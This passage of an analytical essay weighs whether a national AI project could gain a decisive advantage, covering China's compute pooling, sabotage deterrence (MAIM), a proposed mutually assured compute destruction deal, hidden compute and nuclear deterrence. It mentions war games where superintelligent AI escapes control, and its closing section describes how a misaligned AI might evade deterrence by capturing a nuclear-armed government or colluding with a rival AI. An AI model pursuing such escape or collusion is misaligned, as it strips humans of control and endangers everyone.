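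Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025, and calls it "peanuts". It comes to about $59 billion a year, or 6% of the nearly $1 trillion invested in AI worldwide in 2026.

The purpose also differs from DeepCent's. Zhang (2026) reports in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* that officials want using computing to be as easy as switching on a light, and expect the work to take decades. A utility spreads compute among many users, but it could still make a later merger easier because the state would already control the connections and many of the buildings.

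Some developers are building separately. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a site that Z.ai reportedly equipped with Chinese chips and has partly switched on. At Horinger's rate of power use, a full gigawatt would run about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, so the site probably holds far fewer chips than its power capacity would allow. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on its own cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

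These projects don't rule out companies quietly sharing research or lending each other chips. A government preparing a secret national project would have good reason to let the companies look independent.

### Could China's share rise later?

Pooling would be worth more if China had a larger share of the world's AI compute. Like Dean, the AI Futures Project expects China to be in a stronger position in the 2030s. If American enforcement is weak, China might make large numbers of competitive chips by the early 2030s. Strict controls on chipmaking equipment might delay this until the late 2030s. The *Europe 2031* forecast reports that the AI Futures Project now expects China's share to rise from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% by the end of this decade.

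China's other advantage is electricity. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) describes a state program to upgrade power grids and computing, among other infrastructure, by 2030. Plentiful power lets China run inefficient chips that an American company might not have the electricity for. The state could also pay the extra cost of Chinese compute, which the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates is 60% more expensive than it would be without export controls.

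But power and money don't help much without chips. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make two years earlier. China would probably need a lot of foreign chips to reach 16% of the world's compute by then.

### One target and fewer teams

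Concentration would make China's compute easier to guard, but a single attack or accident could do more damage. In *AI 2027*, the zone where China pools its compute cuts its outside connections, and American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage. But the zone has 70% of China's AI compute by December 2027, so a power failure, successful sabotage or a military strike could stop most of the country's AI research at once. An attacker would find it much harder to stop research spread across 60 operators and 1,000 data centers.

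A national project would also take chips from companies that are doing well with what they have, such as Z.ai (GLM 5.3), Moonshot (Kimi K3) and ByteDance (the video model Seedance). If DeepCent took 90% of the country's compute, the other companies would have to share the remaining 10%. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users, so the government would have to cut back that service or leave the project with fewer chips.

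Pooling ideas would probably help China less than pooling chips. Several leading Chinese developers already publish their models, so their competitors can study and build on them. A merged project would avoid some duplicated experiments, but if it kept its discoveries secret from the United States, it would also have to keep them from Chinese researchers outside the project.

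## Could rivals stop a project before its share became decisive?

Rivals could probably slow a leading project, but they might not act early enough to stop it. They could sabotage its data centers, cut off its supply of chips or threaten war. These options become more tempting as the project pulls ahead, so a growing share of compute can also endanger it. Even if nobody attacks, the project has to turn its lead in research into power over countries with nuclear weapons.

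### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches its missiles because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state holds back from racing to superintelligence because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

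Rivals have reason to fear the project because it might use its superintelligence to dominate them, or lose control of an AI that might then dominate everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be relatively easy, with options ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They also think the leading AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters bids for dominance. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, presents deterrence as one of three strategies, alongside keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and making more chips domestically.

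A state with 5% of the world's compute might be unable to outpace a project with 50%, but it could still damage it. A project therefore may not be able to secure a decisive strategic advantage just by acquiring chips.

The leader could use sabotage too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recommends that a US project work closely with a counterintelligence effort that disrupts similar projects abroad. *AI 2040* includes sabotaging China among the alternatives to its main plan, according to a summary by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. If a merged American project with 50% of the world's compute destroyed all of China's 10%, its share of the remaining compute would rise only to 56%, but it would no longer face a rival national project.

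### Would rivals notice in time?

States can deter a bid for dominance only if they can recognize one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China would probably fail to do so. They could miss an important advance until it was too late, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack needlessly. Satellites can show how large a data center is, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better AI.

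False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival makes a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of bids, but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of their alarms would be genuine, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no bid.

Secrecy also has limits. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that companies might want to hide AI research that could produce extremely powerful systems within months. It says they might fail because foreign spies would probably find out, employees might talk, and a project that large needs a conspicuous amount of electricity. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply penetrated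 all the American AI companies.

Rivals might still wait too long. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games. In many of them, though not most, the United States and China agree to shut AI down, but usually too late, because a superintelligent AI has already escaped control. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders currently believe that waiting favors them, and a government that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a war.

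### How much would an attack achieve?

A leading project's chips are spread across many sites. Even Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, has only about 2% of the compute that the world may have at the end of 2026. Destroying a given share of a project's chips also reduces its research speed by a smaller share if λ, the exponent on compute in the earlier growth model, is below 1. The table below shows how long six months of research would take if the project couldn't replace the chips it lost.

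| Compute destroyed | Months needed if λ is 0.5 | Months needed if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 12 |
| 75% | 12 | 24 |
| 90% | 19 | 60 |

A rival would have to destroy half to three quarters of the project's chips to delay it by six months. A project whose compute was tripling every year could recover from losing half its chips in about eight months if its suppliers were still working. It would probably also have backup copies of its models.

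An attacker might gain more by quietly spoiling the project's research than by destroying its chips. The project would then have to work out what had gone wrong and how much of its work it could still trust. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that developers can't add protection against such sabotage later, because important infrastructure takes years to build and nobody can redesign chips overnight. A project that expects superintelligence within two or three years may therefore have to develop it in data centers that a determined state can sabotage.

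### The danger of escalation

A bid for AI dominance would be harder to recognize than a nuclear launch because it could look like a large training run, a merger of AI companies or a year of unusually high chip purchases. Longterm Wiki reports that critics at MIRI, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have objected to these unclear red lines and to the risk of escalation. If the two sides disagree about where the line is, one may cross it without meaning to, see the other's response as an unprovoked attack, and retaliate.

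A government deciding whether to attack would have to compare two dangers. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of domination × harm from domination > chance of war × harm from war

Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of dominating the world, and sabotage would halve that chance but carry a 5% risk of starting a nuclear war. Sabotage makes sense if domination would be at least a third as bad as nuclear war. If the leader's chance were only 2%, domination would have to be at least five times as bad as nuclear war. This helps explain why states might tolerate a rival's early growth but turn to sabotage once its lead was obvious.

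Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce the risk by making clear in advance how they would respond, building data centers away from cities, and letting rivals verify what they are doing. According to Longterm Wiki, defenders of MAIM say it describes an existing danger and could provide a basis for international agreements. That is a fair reply to people who think the idea itself creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the deterrence will work.

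### Mutually assured compute destruction

Kokotajlo and colleagues propose a more formal kind of deterrence in *AI 2040*, which they call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would agree in advance to make their new data centers easy for each other to destroy. That way, neither would have to bomb the other's territory to stop a dangerous project.

The agreement needs this safeguard because it holds back AI research while the world keeps making chips. If it then collapsed, everyone could race much faster than before. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought paper criticizing the plan, Tom Davidson calculates that if an intelligence explosion would have taken a year at the start of the deal, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The calculation is based on world compute growing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold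 by 2040, and on the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an explosion about five times as fast.

Each country would therefore put its new compute within its rival's reach.

| What could be destroyed | Where it would be | Who could destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| New American data centers | A country near China, such as Mongolia | China |
| New Chinese data centers | A country near the United States, such as Canada | The United States |
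| New chip factories and robots | Special economic zones | The rival country |
| Compute equal to what each country had before the deal | Storage | Nobody, under the agreement |

The new chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, because each country might suspect a hidden flaw in the codes but would almost certainly know where a building is. He expects a data center's staff to destroy the chips if a rival's troops are about to seize the building.

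Under this arrangement, a larger share of the new compute would do little to help a country dominate the others, because a country with 60% of the new chips could lose all of them once it tried to use them that way. But the United States would still have its original advantage. According to Forethought's account of the plan's forecast, destroying the new chips in 2040 would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

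That gives China a strong reason not to carry out its threat, which is part of Davidson's most serious objection. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it could stop a country from punishing a violation. If America broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep its data centers and join the race. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy the new factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

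Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and thinks it should be, because he doesn't want governments destroying each other's compute over a tariff. He thinks they would do it if they believed a rival was about to disempower them, and would use ordinary diplomacy for anything less frightening. He accepts that a country might build superintelligence anyway, betting that the others wouldn't carry out their threat. He still thinks this would be better than today's race, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risks.

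His reply is stronger for slow, visible violations than for sudden ones. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, a government that debated for several days would lose much of the time it had to respond. The AI Futures Project proposes publishing research logs as the work happens, so rival companies and governments can raise the alarm immediately. Davidson worries that a cheater could tamper with the monitoring or defend its data centers long enough to finish. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, though this would give AI control over the most dangerous decision in the agreement.

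The arrangement also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centers within America's reach and some within China's. Neither could then destroy all of Europe's compute alone, and America would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

Davidson instead leans toward limiting the growth of compute and letting algorithms improve slowly. Rivals would then have fewer chips to race with if an agreement broke down. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but points out that governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data center.

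### How much hidden compute would be dangerous?

A country could also get around the agreement by hiding chips before it began. *AI 2040*'s supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a skillful Chinese effort starting a year early could get 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the project. In the scenario's story about Chinese cheating, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

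These amounts are plausible given how many chips smugglers have already moved. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China by the end of 2025 would be about 0.3% of those 200 million. But the Chinese government doesn't hold all of these chips. Kokotajlo worries that it may not know where they are, in which case it couldn't prove that it was keeping its side of a deal.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a project with the hidden 1.5% of a country's compute would take more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The growth model gives a similar result. If ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, λ is about 0.7. Suppose a leading lab with 20% of the world's compute was a year from superintelligence when the deal began. The table below shows how long a hidden project would take with equally good algorithms but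 no additional chips.

| Hidden compute, as a share of the world's total at the start of the deal | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41 |
| 0.7% | 10 |
| 1.4% | 6 |
| 2% | 5 |
| 7% | 2 |

A project with 0.7% could therefore threaten an agreement that lasted a decade, while one that had to finish within two years would need about 7%. At the top of the supplement's range, a project could finish in a little over six years, well before 2040. A hidden project could copy published algorithms, which would shorten these times, but broken chips that it couldn't replace would lengthen them.

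Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading labs could do it in a few months with their much larger supply of chips. He concludes that people who think hidden projects make an agreement impossible should be even more worried about the current race.

A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, gives a chance of around 10% that a hidden project builds AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It gives a chance of about 50% that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by then. On these estimates, open defection is a larger threat than a hidden project.

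The danger also depends on how much AI other countries have. In a discussion he and colleagues held with readers, Kokotajlo said that 100,000 hidden GPUs would confer little advantage in *AI 2040*, where other countries have plenty of advanced AI, but might matter much more if the world had dismantled its chip industry and stopped building AI. A reader disagreed, arguing that a cheater in that world would also lack the robots and factories needed to use its AI's ideas. The reader thought that spies would probably expose the project and that other countries would bomb it.

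### A war over Taiwan

China could also try to stop an American project by cutting off its supply of chips from TSMC in Taiwan. A war there would hurt American companies most, because they are adding the most compute, but they would keep the chips they already had.

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* is a forum story that borrows most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027*. In it, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. The United States and China both start building replacements, which will take more than four years. Until then, hardly anyone can get more compute.

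A real shortage that began at the end of 2026 would keep each country's share of compute nearly fixed. China would start with about 5% of the world's compute, not counting chips it rents abroad. If Huawei kept making the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips a year and nobody else made any, China's share would rise to about 11% after four years. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the share would reach only about 6%. The assumption that nobody else makes chips is too severe, since Intel has factories in the United States. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a lower estimate of Huawei's current output, 1% to 2% of American production.

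A freeze would preserve the American advantage and make it harder to overcome, because a rival without new chips can't build up to the amount of compute the leader used earlier. China would therefore gain from a freeze only if it expected to fall further behind in peacetime.

Governments could still change companies' shares by moving existing chips between them. In the story, the American president limits the fraction of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself, while China pools its compute and steals American research. By early 2027, China has the better AI, although OpenBrain had the largest computing cluster when the shortage began. But neither country gets far ahead, because algorithms improve more slowly and nobody can build a much larger model. If chips wear out after about five years, a long shortage would eventually favor whichever country first rebuilt its factories.

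### Overcoming nuclear deterrence

A project that survived all this would still need a way to counter its rivals' nuclear weapons. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, by one of the MAIM paper's authors, says that a monopoly on power would probably require undermining MAD, which it calls "a high bar". The leader would have to destroy nearly all of an opponent's weapons before they could be used, stop those that survived, or persuade the opponent not to fire.

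Disarming a nuclear-armed opponent would require near-perfect results. Suppose the opponent has 500 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, and defenses stop 90% of the rest. Five still get through. To bring the expected number below one, the attack and the defenses would each have to stop about 96% of the warheads they faced. The leader would also need to trust those figures without having tested the whole plan.

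Analysts disagree about whether superintelligence would give a project a decisive military advantage over nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, Davidson expects that it eventually would, and Winter-Levy is more doubtful. Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take. An AI might design excellent defenses within weeks, but people would still have to build, install and test them.

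The time needed to build weapons could be longer than the project's lead. Suppose a project reaches superintelligence in 12 months, has twice its rival's compute, and needs another 18 months to build weapons that can overcome a nuclear arsenal. If λ is 0.5 and the two started at the same point, the rival reaches superintelligence five months after the leader and has 13 months to prepare before the weapons are ready. To finish the weapons before the rival caught up, the leader would need more than six times its rival's compute, or more than two and a half times if λ is 1.

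A misaligned AI might be harder to deter than a government, because it might not care how many people died. But it would still need electricity and chip factories, which rivals could threaten until it could protect or replace them. It could also avoid this threat by gaining control of a nuclear-armed government or making a deal with a rival AI.

Nuclear weapons give the weaker side a way to resist, but they also make the period before it loses its deterrent especially dangerous. A government that learned its arsenal would be useless in six months might threaten the leader's data centers while the threat still worked. The leader would then have to stop, offer a convincing guarantee, or gamble that the government was bluffing.
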